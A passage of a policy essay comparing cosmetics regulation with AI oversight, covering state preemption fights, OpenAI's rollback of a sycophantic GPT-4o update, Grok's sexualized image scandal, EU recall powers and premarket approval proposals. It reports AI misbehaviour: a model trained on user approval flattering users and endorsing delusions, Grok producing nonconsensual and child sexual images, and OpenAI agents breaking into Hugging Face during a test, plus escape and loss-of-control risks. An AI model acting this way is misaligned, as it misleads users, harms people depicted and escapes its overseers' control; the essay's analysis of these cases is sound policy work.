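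Republican leaders in Washington have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed long-term ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In November, lawmakers considered adding a similar provision to the yearly defense bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). They argued that AI poses serious risks, especially to children, and that states must be free to use existing laws and develop new ones. Congress left the provision out of the bill.

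President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. This one relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Federal Communications Commission had suggested in September that it might use its own powers to override state laws. Bonta and other attorneys general opposed this in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

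Supporters of federal preemption, in which federal rules displace state ones, say fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, particularly start-ups, and slow American developers as they compete with China. Some Democrats also prefer national rules. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that it is better to regulate AI at the federal level.

The complaint about conflicting rules has some merit. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a similar law that Illinois has passed, and one incident could soon require reports to three states on different schedules. But the burden is small for now, because the reporting duties in California and New York apply only to developers of extremely large models, who have the resources to send a short form to two offices.

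Congress overrode state reporting rules for cosmetics in 2022, but the same law created a federal duty to report. The AI proposals of 2025 would have removed state duties without creating a federal one. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Mission Local notes, so overriding SB 53 and the RAISE Act now would leave developers with no general duty to report even a catastrophe to the government.

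Both states can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own. New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard, according to Davis Polk. California can do the same if the federal standard is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. California's law, SB 53, allows this even for a guidance document, so a voluntary federal framework could qualify. A developer that chose to follow such a framework would violate California law if it failed to meet the federal standard.

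## Withdrawing a released AI model: GPT-4o and Grok

After an incident report, someone still has to change, restrict or withdraw the harmful AI model. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT agree with users far too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within five days without a regulator's order. X, Elon Musk's social network, took longer to restrict its chatbot, Grok, after people used it to make sexualized images of real women and children. Regulators in Britain and the EU opened cases against X in January 2026 and have not announced a decision in either.

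### An update that told people what they wanted to hear

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score their answers. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked helpful on its own. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to please users instead of answering them honestly.

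The updated model endorsed people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and the results on standard sets of questions, including those about behavior, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update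 because the trial users liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal, namely whether users approved of the answers. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test even if its advice is bad.

OpenAI then withdrew the update quickly:

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI starts releasing the update.
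- **Friday, April 25:** the release is complete.
- **Sunday, April 27:** after two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving. Late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm.
- **Monday, April 28:** it starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday, April 29:** free users have the old version back, and chief executive Sam Altman says paying users will get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

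The episode lasted five days, while California now allows 15 days for reporting an incident. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days could expose many people. OpenAI did not say how many received dangerous advice or acted on it.

The fault was also unusually easy to notice, since users could see the flattery and post examples of it. If a model slightly marked down one group of job applicants, OpenAI could withdraw it just as fast, but might take years to discover the problem.

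OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Users who noticed ChatGPT behaving oddly therefore had no notice of a new version that might explain it, like customers of a shampoo company that changed its recipe without telling them. OpenAI promised to announce even small updates in future, test for sycophancy before release, and treat problems with behavior and personality as grounds for blocking a release. It also admitted that it had given too little attention to how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

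### The cost of taking a model away

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after users objected. Some had become attached to the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Others told the company that they needed more time to move creative projects to a new model, or that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

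OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29, 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day. That figure probably understates how much its remaining users relied on it, because most people may not have had the option. If 5 percent of users were paying subscribers and only they could choose GPT-4o, the share among them would be:

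0.1% ÷ 5% = 2%

OpenAI could give two weeks' notice because it was retiring an old product rather than responding to an emergency. A regulator dealing with a dangerous model might have to act the same day. The users' objections are a reason to warn people and help them switch, but not a good reason to leave such a model running. People who owned contaminated Claire's eye shadow, by contrast, did not need time to adjust to a different product.

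Businesses can depend on a model even more heavily. A company that builds a product on an AI model often tests its software with one fixed version. A newer version might be better on average and still break that software, for example by arranging its answers differently. On February 14, 2026, Patel, a customer of Microsoft's cloud service, asked on a support forum whether a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, would become unavailable there on March 31. Patel needed to switch "before my prod goes down", meaning the company's live service (Patel, 2026, *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*). One forum post does not show how common the problem is, but any business whose live service depends on a model would be in serious trouble if that model were suddenly withdrawn.

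OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to these customers through its programming interface after removing it from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says organizations can keep some older models for a limited transition period. Removing a model from a well-known app may therefore leave it running inside many others. An order to withdraw a dangerous model would have to cover every service that offers it, just as a recall of Dana's hair relaxer would have to cover the other brands from the same factory.

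### Sexualized images made with Grok

In late 2025, people on X found they could post a photo of a real person and tell Grok to undress that person. Outsiders were able to measure the problem because Grok posted many of the images publicly. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, starting December 25, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, said that Grok had produced sexualized images of children as well as adults (PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026)).

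The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Researchers could not have made similar counts of ChatGPT's bad advice in April 2025, because those conversations were private.

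Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026, and gave it until January 9 to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok (Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*).

Within days X said it had taken steps to stop people from editing photos into explicit images. On January 15 Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* by the law firm CMS. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal. If the restriction depends on the user's location, it does not protect a woman in London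 from a user in a country without such a law.

The restrictions also seem to have worked badly. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article does not give the date of the tests.

The investigations have moved much more slowly than X's first response. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open on October 14, nine months after it began. Ofcom had found that some users could see pornography on X without proving their age. After X fixed this, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and X's handling of complaints. Before Ofcom can fine X, it must issue a provisional notice, give X a chance to respond, and then make a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10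 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The EU opened its own case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. X may argue that Grok was a separate service, but Vergnolle rejects this because Grok was either part of X or closely tied to it. That seems right, since people used the chatbot by replying to posts on X. Risk reports are of little use to regulators if companies can leave out their riskiest products.

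On December 2, 2026, the EU banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child abuse images. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers need adequate safeguards, such as software that detects abuse, before they offer an image generator in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

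The ban should make cases easier to prove, as the FDA's ban on methylene chloride did. EU regulators can focus on whether a system makes the prohibited images and has adequate safeguards. They still have to enforce the ban against the companies behind these systems. Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU about a day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the ban.

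### Five ways to withdraw a model

Recalling an AI model could mean several different things. The table compares the main options with what a cosmetics company can do.

| Action | What happens | Nearest equivalent for a cosmetic | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The developer puts an earlier version back on its servers | Replacing every jar, even those in bathrooms, with the old recipe | Any faults the earlier version had |
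| Disabling a feature | The developer blocks one kind of request, such as undressing a photo | None, since a label can forbid a use but not prevent it | Requests worded to get around the block |
| Blocking one country | The developer or local internet providers refuse connections | Stopping imports at the border | Users elsewhere, and people who disguise their location |
| Ending the service | The developer stops running the model for everyone | Stopping distribution and recalling every jar at once | Copies on other companies' servers |
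| Deleting the weights | The developer erases its copies of the model | Destroying the remaining stock | Copies elsewhere, and the data and code to train a similar model |

A developer can withdraw a hosted model faster than a shampoo company can recall its bottles because customers never have a copy of the model. A change on the developer's servers both stops distribution and removes the model from use. OpenAI's rollback took a day mainly because the company wanted to keep ChatGPT stable while it switched versions.

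Deleting a model's weights adds little protection once the developer has secured them and ended the service, and it would prevent investigators from rerunning a harmful conversation on the same version to see what went wrong. It would usually be better to make the developer keep a locked copy until any investigation or lawsuit is over.

Withdrawing an image generator also doesn't remove the images people have already made, so it requires a second stage that a cosmetics recall doesn't. Disabling the feature in Grok could prevent new images, but X would have to find and delete the old ones, and it couldn't delete copies that people had saved or posted elsewhere.

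Open model weights are harder to withdraw than cosmetics once people have downloaded them. A commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody could have rolled GPT-4o back if it had been an open model. A developer could still take down the official files, ask other websites to remove their copies, warn users and publish a corrected version. But it couldn't make anyone delete a copy, and copies don't get used up as cosmetics do.

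These steps would work better for faults that users didn't want. Most businesses running a sycophantic open model would probably be glad to replace it, but someone who downloaded an image model to make fake nude images of classmates would keep the old version because it lacked the new safeguards.

### Who can order a withdrawal

The EU has the clearest legal power to withdraw a general-purpose model. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can ask a developer to do any of the following where "necessary and appropriate", according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*:

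- comply with its general duties under Articles 53 and 54;
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU;
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with a request under Article 93. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that these enforcement powers began only on August 2, 2026, too late for the images Grok generated in January.

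Oddly, the wording requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, but does not explicitly require one before a recall. A developer would have a good argument that a recall, as the most drastic measure, needs at least as much evidence as a milder one.

It is also unclear what recalling a model would involve. The AI Act defines recalling an AI system, meaning the finished product, as getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling it, and has no separate definition for a model. Ending access to a hosted model would clearly fit the definition for systems, but a developer of open weights could not retrieve or disable other people's copies.

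Article 93 sets no deadline and does not itself provide for a hearing. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and can make any promises the developer makes about systemic risk legally binding. The Act's introduction, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives developers the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product safety checks. Under that regulation, a company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect, unless the matter is too urgent.

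Newer rules let the European Commission act faster. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows urgent interim measures if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first look points to a violation. It can then keep a model off the market before it opens a case that could lead to a fine. In such a case, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

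The Commission can also demand the same access to a model that the developer's employees have, including access to the weights. It can make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the Commission's inspectors are testing. The FDA has no comparable access to a cosmetic's recipe. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that would do this work, has few staff. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

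Article 93 might not have applied to the sycophantic GPT-4o even if it had been in force. Widespread bad advice could harm public health, but the Act's definition of systemic risk, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers only risks specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". OpenAI could have argued that flattery is not such a capability.

In the most serious cases, Britain's Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make advertisers and payment companies stop dealing with it. Ofcom cannot block a service by itself. According to *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, by the law firm Katten, a chatbot falls outside the law if it talks only to its own user, does not search multiple websites and cannot make pornography. Grok's images clearly fell within the law once people shared them on X.

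The US federal government appears to have no general power to order an AI model off the market. The FDA can order recalls of medical devices, which can include AI software that reads scans, but that power would not cover an ordinary chatbot built on the same model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on incident reports and fines. To force a model's withdrawal, a state attorney general would have to persuade a judge to stop an illegal business practice, under laws like those cited in California's suit against OpenAI.

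### What an AI recall order would need

OpenAI's rollback suggests that a regulator will rarely need to order a withdrawal when a fault embarrasses the developer and an earlier version is available. An order would matter more when a company refuses to withdraw its product, as Claire's did at first, or when its fix does not work.

To justify an order, a regulator should have to show that a particular version does something harmful and that serious harm is reasonably likely to follow. A regulator could easily have shown the first for Grok, since anyone with an account could test it. The regulator should count harm to people who never used the product, because the women and children in the photos were not necessarily Grok users. It should also consider the combined risk to everyone, as with asbestos in make-up, rather than the risk to each user separately.

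The hearing is harder to get right. Under the 2022 Act, the FDA can stop sales of a cosmetic first and hold a hearing within 10 days. An AI regulator that had to wait 10 days before doing anything about Grok could have allowed, at the estimated rate:

200,000 × 10 = 2,000,000 more images

A better rule would let the regulator order the developer to disable a feature or restore an earlier version within 24 hours. The order would expire after 10 days unless the regulator confirmed it after a hearing. OpenAI's rollback suggests a large developer can meet the 24-hour deadline. A mistaken order would also be easier to reverse than a mistaken cosmetics recall, since the developer could switch the feature back on without replacing stock.

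Withdrawing a model by mistake could cut off a hospital or a small business for days, so the regulator should start with the narrowest measure likely to work. Blocking requests to undress people in images would not affect a company that uses the same model to summarize invoices. If only the newest version is faulty, businesses could keep using an older one. If the whole model must be withdrawn, they should get time to switch unless the danger is immediate.

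A government could also misuse the power to switch off a chatbot because it dislikes the chatbot's answers. Musk has accused Grok's critics of looking for an "excuse for censorship". The risk of censorship is a weak defense of sexualized images of children, but it is a good reason to list the harms that can justify a shutdown order and to give developers a quick appeal to a court.

The order should end when independent tests show that the fault is gone. The developer's assurance would not be enough, because Reuters could still get Grok to make the images X had promised to prevent. For open-weight models, the regulator could check that the developer had removed its files and warned the people it could reach, but it would never know how many copies remained in use.

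## Checks before release, for cosmetics in Europe and for AI models

A recall or rollback begins only after people are using a harmful product. Premarket approval is one of several ways to act earlier. The EU doesn't approve finished cosmetics, but before selling one, a company must get a safety report from a qualified assessor, notify the authorities and follow official lists of ingredients. Proposals for AI models also range from telling the government about a planned training run to getting its permission.

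### A safety report without approval

Suppose the company behind Dana's hair relaxer wants to sell it in France. *Regulation (EC) No 1223/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) requires every cosmetic to have a "responsible person" based in the EU, normally the importer if the product is foreign. Even with a warning on the jar, the relaxer must be safe under normal or "reasonably foreseeable" conditions of use, which probably include leaving it on a few minutes too long.

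The importer must arrange a safety assessment by someone with a university qualification in pharmacy, toxicology, medicine or a similar subject. The assessor considers how people will use the relaxer and how much of each ingredient is likely to enter the body, then weighs the existing evidence. The regulation does not require the assessor to be independent, so a company could use its own toxicologist.

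The safety report goes into a product file, along with a description of how the factory makes the relaxer. The importer must keep the file for ten years after the last batch goes on the market, and national authorities can read it during routine checks. A US company must also hold adequate safety evidence, but the FDA needs grounds to suspect a serious danger before it can read that evidence. If the importer keeps its file in France, a French inspector could spot a weak safety report before the relaxer burned anyone.

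The importer also has to notify the European Commission before sale. The notice identifies the product and describes its composition in enough detail for doctors to treat someone it harms, typically by giving the maximum concentration of each type of ingredient. The Commission shares this information with poison centers, so a doctor treating a child who has swallowed the relaxer could find out roughly how much alkali it contains. In the United States, the company could wait up to 120 days after the first sale to list the relaxer, and the listing would not include ingredient amounts.

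### Ingredient lists and missing evidence

The EU bans some cosmetic ingredients and restricts others. For colors, preservatives and filters that block ultraviolet light, it allows only the substances on its lists. This means the EU approves some ingredients in advance, but not finished products. The United States does much the same, but only for colors.

Some bans follow from a separate EU law on chemicals. If that law puts a substance in its top two categories for causing cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, cosmetics can't contain it unless it qualifies for an exception. To qualify, the substance must meet food safety rules, have no suitable alternative and be for a particular use with known exposure. The EU's scientific committee on consumer safety must also find it safe.

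In January 2026 the Commission published a regulation adding 18 substances to the prohibited and restricted lists, according to *Omnibus Act VIII* (2026), a notice from Ireland's health products regulator, the HPRA. Companies had until May 1 to remove affected products from the market. The whole process took longer, because EU authorities had to classify the substances first. Even so, a rule that turns a classification into a ban leaves less room for the kind of delay that has held up the FDA's formaldehyde ban since 2023.

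Nanomaterials, which manufacturers make with structures as small as a billionth of a meter, get an extra check. A company must generally notify the Commission six months before selling a cosmetic that contains one, and supply safety data. If the Commission has concerns, it asks the scientific committee for an opinion, which is due within six months. The timing can leave a gap:

- **January 1:** the company notifies the Commission.
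- **February 1:** the Commission asks for an opinion.
- **July 1:** the company can start selling.
- **August 1:** the opinion is due.

The check therefore gives officials advance notice, but the product may go on sale before they finish reviewing it. The Commission can still restrict a nanomaterial that poses a potential risk, even when there is "insufficient data". In the United States, missing data usually helps the seller, as it did with the 19 PFAS whose safety the FDA could not determine.

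### Europe's narrower injury reports

European companies must report "serious undesirable effects" to national authorities, which share the reports with other EU countries. Distributors must report them too, according to EUR-Lex's *Safer cosmetics for people in the EU*, the EU's summary of the regulation. Unlike an American shop, a French shop that learned of a serious injury from the relaxer would have to report it.

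However, the European definition covers fewer injuries. It includes death, an immediate risk to life, hospitalization, disability, temporary or permanent functional incapacity, and birth defects. The US list adds infections, second-degree burns and significant hair loss. Someone who went bald after using WEN might not have had a reportable injury in Europe. The European definition also covers only reactions "attributable to" using the product, whereas a US company must report an injury associated with its use.

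The table compares the two systems.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evidence | Report by a qualified assessor before sale | Adequate records in no set form |
| Notice to authorities | Before sale | Up to 120 days after first sale |
| Ingredients that need approval | Most colors, preservatives and UV filters | Most colors |
| When officials can read the safety evidence | During routine checks | When they reasonably suspect a serious danger |
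| Batch number or similar code on the package | Required | Voluntary |
| Who must report serious injuries | Responsible person and distributors | Company named on the label |

Injury reports can't show whether the US or the European system protects people better, because the two define reportable injuries differently and US companies didn't have to report them until the end of 2023. A fairer comparison would follow similar groups of users on both continents, or test the same types of product from shops in both.

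Individual cases show some limits of Europe's checks. The Dutch regulator had to order Claire's to remove products from shops, although EU law already required a safety report for each one. An assessor can approve the talc in an eye shadow's recipe without knowing that a later delivery of talc contains asbestos. A dishonest seller might never commission a report. The European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group, sent the Commission a submission, *Attachment EEB Feedback to the Targeted consultation on CPR Evaluation* (2026), that refers to the group's earlier concerns about weak enforcement, online sales and skin lighteners containing mercury.

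That consultation was part of the Commission's first evaluation of the regulation since 2013. The final report was due by mid-2026, according to Personal Care Insights' *European Commission announces first cosmetics regulation evaluation in over a decade*.

### What a safety report could do for an AI model

An AI law could copy Europe's approach to cosmetics. Before releasing a model, a developer would get a signed safety report from a qualified assessor, keep the test results where a regulator could read them, and notify the regulator of the model's name and version. The developer could then release the model without waiting for the regulator's decision.

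Such a rule might have helped with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because an assessor would have had to address the testers' doubts in writing. The assessor might still have signed the report, since the standard tests looked good. Toxicologists have established methods for estimating a safe dose, but no comparable method exists for estimating how often a chatbot will encourage someone's delusions.

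A product can also pass careful tests that don't check whether it is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, recounts how the maker of Elixir Sulfanilamide checked the medicine's flavor, appearance and fragrance in 1937, but not whether it was poisonous. The company then shipped 633 crates. An AI safety report would need to cover a minimum set of dangers, so that a developer could not choose only the tests its model was likely to pass.

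The report would also make monitoring after release more useful. The EU requires companies to update a cosmetic's safety report as new information arrives. For AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring that would compare the developer's earlier risk analysis with data on which products contain the model, how people use them and what incidents occur. Suppose a developer predicted dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 10,000 health conversations, but later found a rate of 1 in 1,000 in its logs. The regulator could investigate the tenfold difference without waiting for someone like Marco to end up in hospital.

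### The case for approval

Under an approval system, a product stays off the market until the regulator approves it. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the AI Now Institute, a US research group, calls the period before approval potentially the most powerful stage at which to regulate. A drug company can't earn anything from a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so the company has a strong reason to cooperate. Large technology companies, by contrast, can treat fines as a cost of doing business. The institute also finds that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a product is on sale.

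Requiring approval also produces evidence. Drug companies studied their medicines more thoroughly because they needed the results to enter the market. If cosmetics companies had needed approval to use PFAS, the FDA would probably have had the toxicity studies it lacked in 2025.

The FDA also asks whether a drug works, and the AI Now Institute argues that AI policy has neglected this question. A hospital might reasonably accept a small risk from software that finds many more tumors than its doctors do, but not from software that finds no more than they do. A regulator that looked only at harm could not tell these cases apart.

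The institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks FDA-style review suits finished applications better than the general-purpose models inside them. A regulator could check software that reads chest X-rays against patients' known diagnoses, but nobody can list in advance every possible harm from a model that also writes code and gives relationship advice. The institute suggests that how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system may be a better guide for such models. At a minimum, it wants developers to document these models clearly enough for others to evaluate the products built on them.

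It also warns against copying the FDA's weaknesses. The agency's hurdles reduce competition, staff move between the agency and the industry, and companies' fees help pay for reviews, which gives the industry some leverage over its regulator.

*Certified Safe* proposes approval for general-purpose models anyway, using the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft as its main example. For any model above a large computing threshold, the process would have four stages:

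1. Before training, the developer describes the model, its expected abilities and its security, and the regulator decides whether to authorize the training.
2. During training, the regulator sets requirements for release, and the developer plans a test for each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the tests and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator specifies how the developer may release it and what safety measures must continue afterwards.

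The process starts before training because a finished model can cause trouble even if the developer never releases it. Thieves could copy its weights, or the developer could use it internally without approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also favors early review and proposes requiring a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe, before development begins. This argument would be difficult to make because the model wouldn't exist yet.

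*Certified Safe* acknowledges that regulators would struggle to write a complete list of requirements and find a reliable test for each. Aircraft engineers know what loads a wing must bear, but AI researchers know less about what a safe general-purpose model must withstand. A computing threshold could also cover harmless models, and it could miss dangerous ones, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold California uses.

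A government could introduce an approval requirement gradually. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), companies would first have to notify the government of planned training runs. Later they might have to submit risk assessments and eventually get permission for particular runs, as companies already must for rocket launches. This would give regulators time to learn which tests work before they had to base decisions on them. But in the early years, officials would have little power to stop a dangerous run.

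### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for several of these checks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers need to slow down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the main elements of the proposed law:

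- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
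- A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to build its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. It could also block training or use inside the company, which goes well beyond the FDA's powers over a cosmetic before sale. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions so that they aren't arbitrary or secret.

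A power to block a release is weaker than a requirement for approval if the developer can go ahead whenever the government does nothing. The FDA's early drug reviews had this weakness, because a company could sell a new drug if the agency didn't act within 60 days. An understaffed AI regulator could let a dangerous model through by missing a deadline. Amodei's plan would be much stronger if it required models to pass its tests before release.

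Anthropic has taken some steps voluntarily. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's 14. He argues that voluntary measures can't be enough, because a single company that ignores them could put the public at risk.

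David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that testing imposes fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb but businesses that make many small custom models can't. Sacks had already said in September that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

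The point about fixed costs is sound. If a review cost $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Anthropic could therefore gain from such a law even if Amodei's concern about safety is sincere. But the plan targets frontier models, and the small custom models Sacks mentions would need testing only if Congress defined its scope to include them. A power to block frontier training would also restrict companies like Anthropic most.

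Exempting every small model would answer Sacks, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of safeguards. The 2022 Act exempts small businesses unless they make higher-risk products. As a compromise, an AI law could likewise exempt small developers unless their models showed a specific dangerous ability. Someone would still have to run a cheap screening test to find out which models had it.

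### When the first accident is too late

Cosmetics may be a poor precedent for the worst harms that people fear from AI. Monitoring after release uses the first injuries to protect later customers. It works best when injuries are frequent enough to form a pattern, visible enough to report, and limited enough that society can learn from them. It also helps if someone can reverse the damage or at least withdraw the product. WEN conditioner fits fairly well, since customers noticed their hair falling out and the company could have stopped selling the product. An engineered pandemic would not fit, because the first case could lead to millions more, and withdrawing the model that helped create the disease would not stop it from spreading.

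Cosmetics can cause irreversible harm too. A woman died after using Lash Lure, and asbestos was found in Claire's make-up. The woman's death could still warn other customers, but a catastrophe that killed a large share of the population, or in which people permanently lost control of AI systems, might leave nobody able to act on the warning.

Rare disasters also make a clean safety record less reassuring. Suppose one kind of model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a safer kind has a 0.2 percent chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is:

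0.98^10 ≈ 0.82 for the more dangerous kind

0.998^10 ≈ 0.98 for the safer kind

Both would probably go a decade without a recorded incident, although one is ten times as dangerous as the other, so incident reports would do little to distinguish them. Reports of near misses would help, but only if the companies recognized such events and the law required them to be reported.

AI can also cause harm before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no released product to monitor. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Requiring approval at release would keep such models from the public, but it would not stop them from being stolen or from escaping a test. Checks for these dangers have to begin before or during training,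 as Amodei and *Certified Safe* both propose.

This is a convincing objection to relying on monitoring alone for catastrophic risks. It is a much weaker argument for licensing every chatbot, because bad medical advice and biased hiring tools have more in common with harmful cosmetics than with catastrophic risks.

### What approval would miss

Supporters of monitoring can reply, as Gailmard and colleagues do, that tests before release miss harms that depend on how people use a product. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is one example. AI medical devices are another. They generally need FDA authorization, yet companies had recalled about 5 percent of those that Ren and colleagues studied. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that such recalls suggest premarket review does not catch every safety problem. It also finds that the FDA's monitoring after sale is weaker than its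 premarket review, and that the gap grows as more devices reach the market.

Regulators should keep monitoring models after approving them, but testing before release is still worthwhile because some dangers depend less on how people ordinarily use a model. For example, testers can check whether an unreleased model gives expert help with a biological weapon. If it does, that would be a strong reason to withhold it, though passing the test would not prove the model safe, because the testers might have missed a request that works.

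Another reply is that approval is slow and protects established companies. The FDA takes 6 to 10 months to review a new drug application, according to *Certified Safe*, and the review follows years of trials. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A review as long as the FDA's could therefore last longer than a developer's lead, and people would wait longer for any benefits. Testing a model for a few severe dangers should take less time than proving that a drug works, but a small company might still run out of money while it waited.

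Models also change often. If OpenAI had needed approval for every change to GPT-4o, the sycophantic update might have taken longer to reach users, but so might a fix. Such a rule would at least need to let developers restore an approved version immediately. For AI medical devices, the FDA uses predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one.

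*Beyond P-Values* (2026) proposes that manufacturers of health care AI keep showing that a changing system stays within agreed limits on risk. Systems with a stable record could face fewer reviews, while those close to the limits would get more. The paper notes that current FDA guidance does not specify how to measure safety over time.

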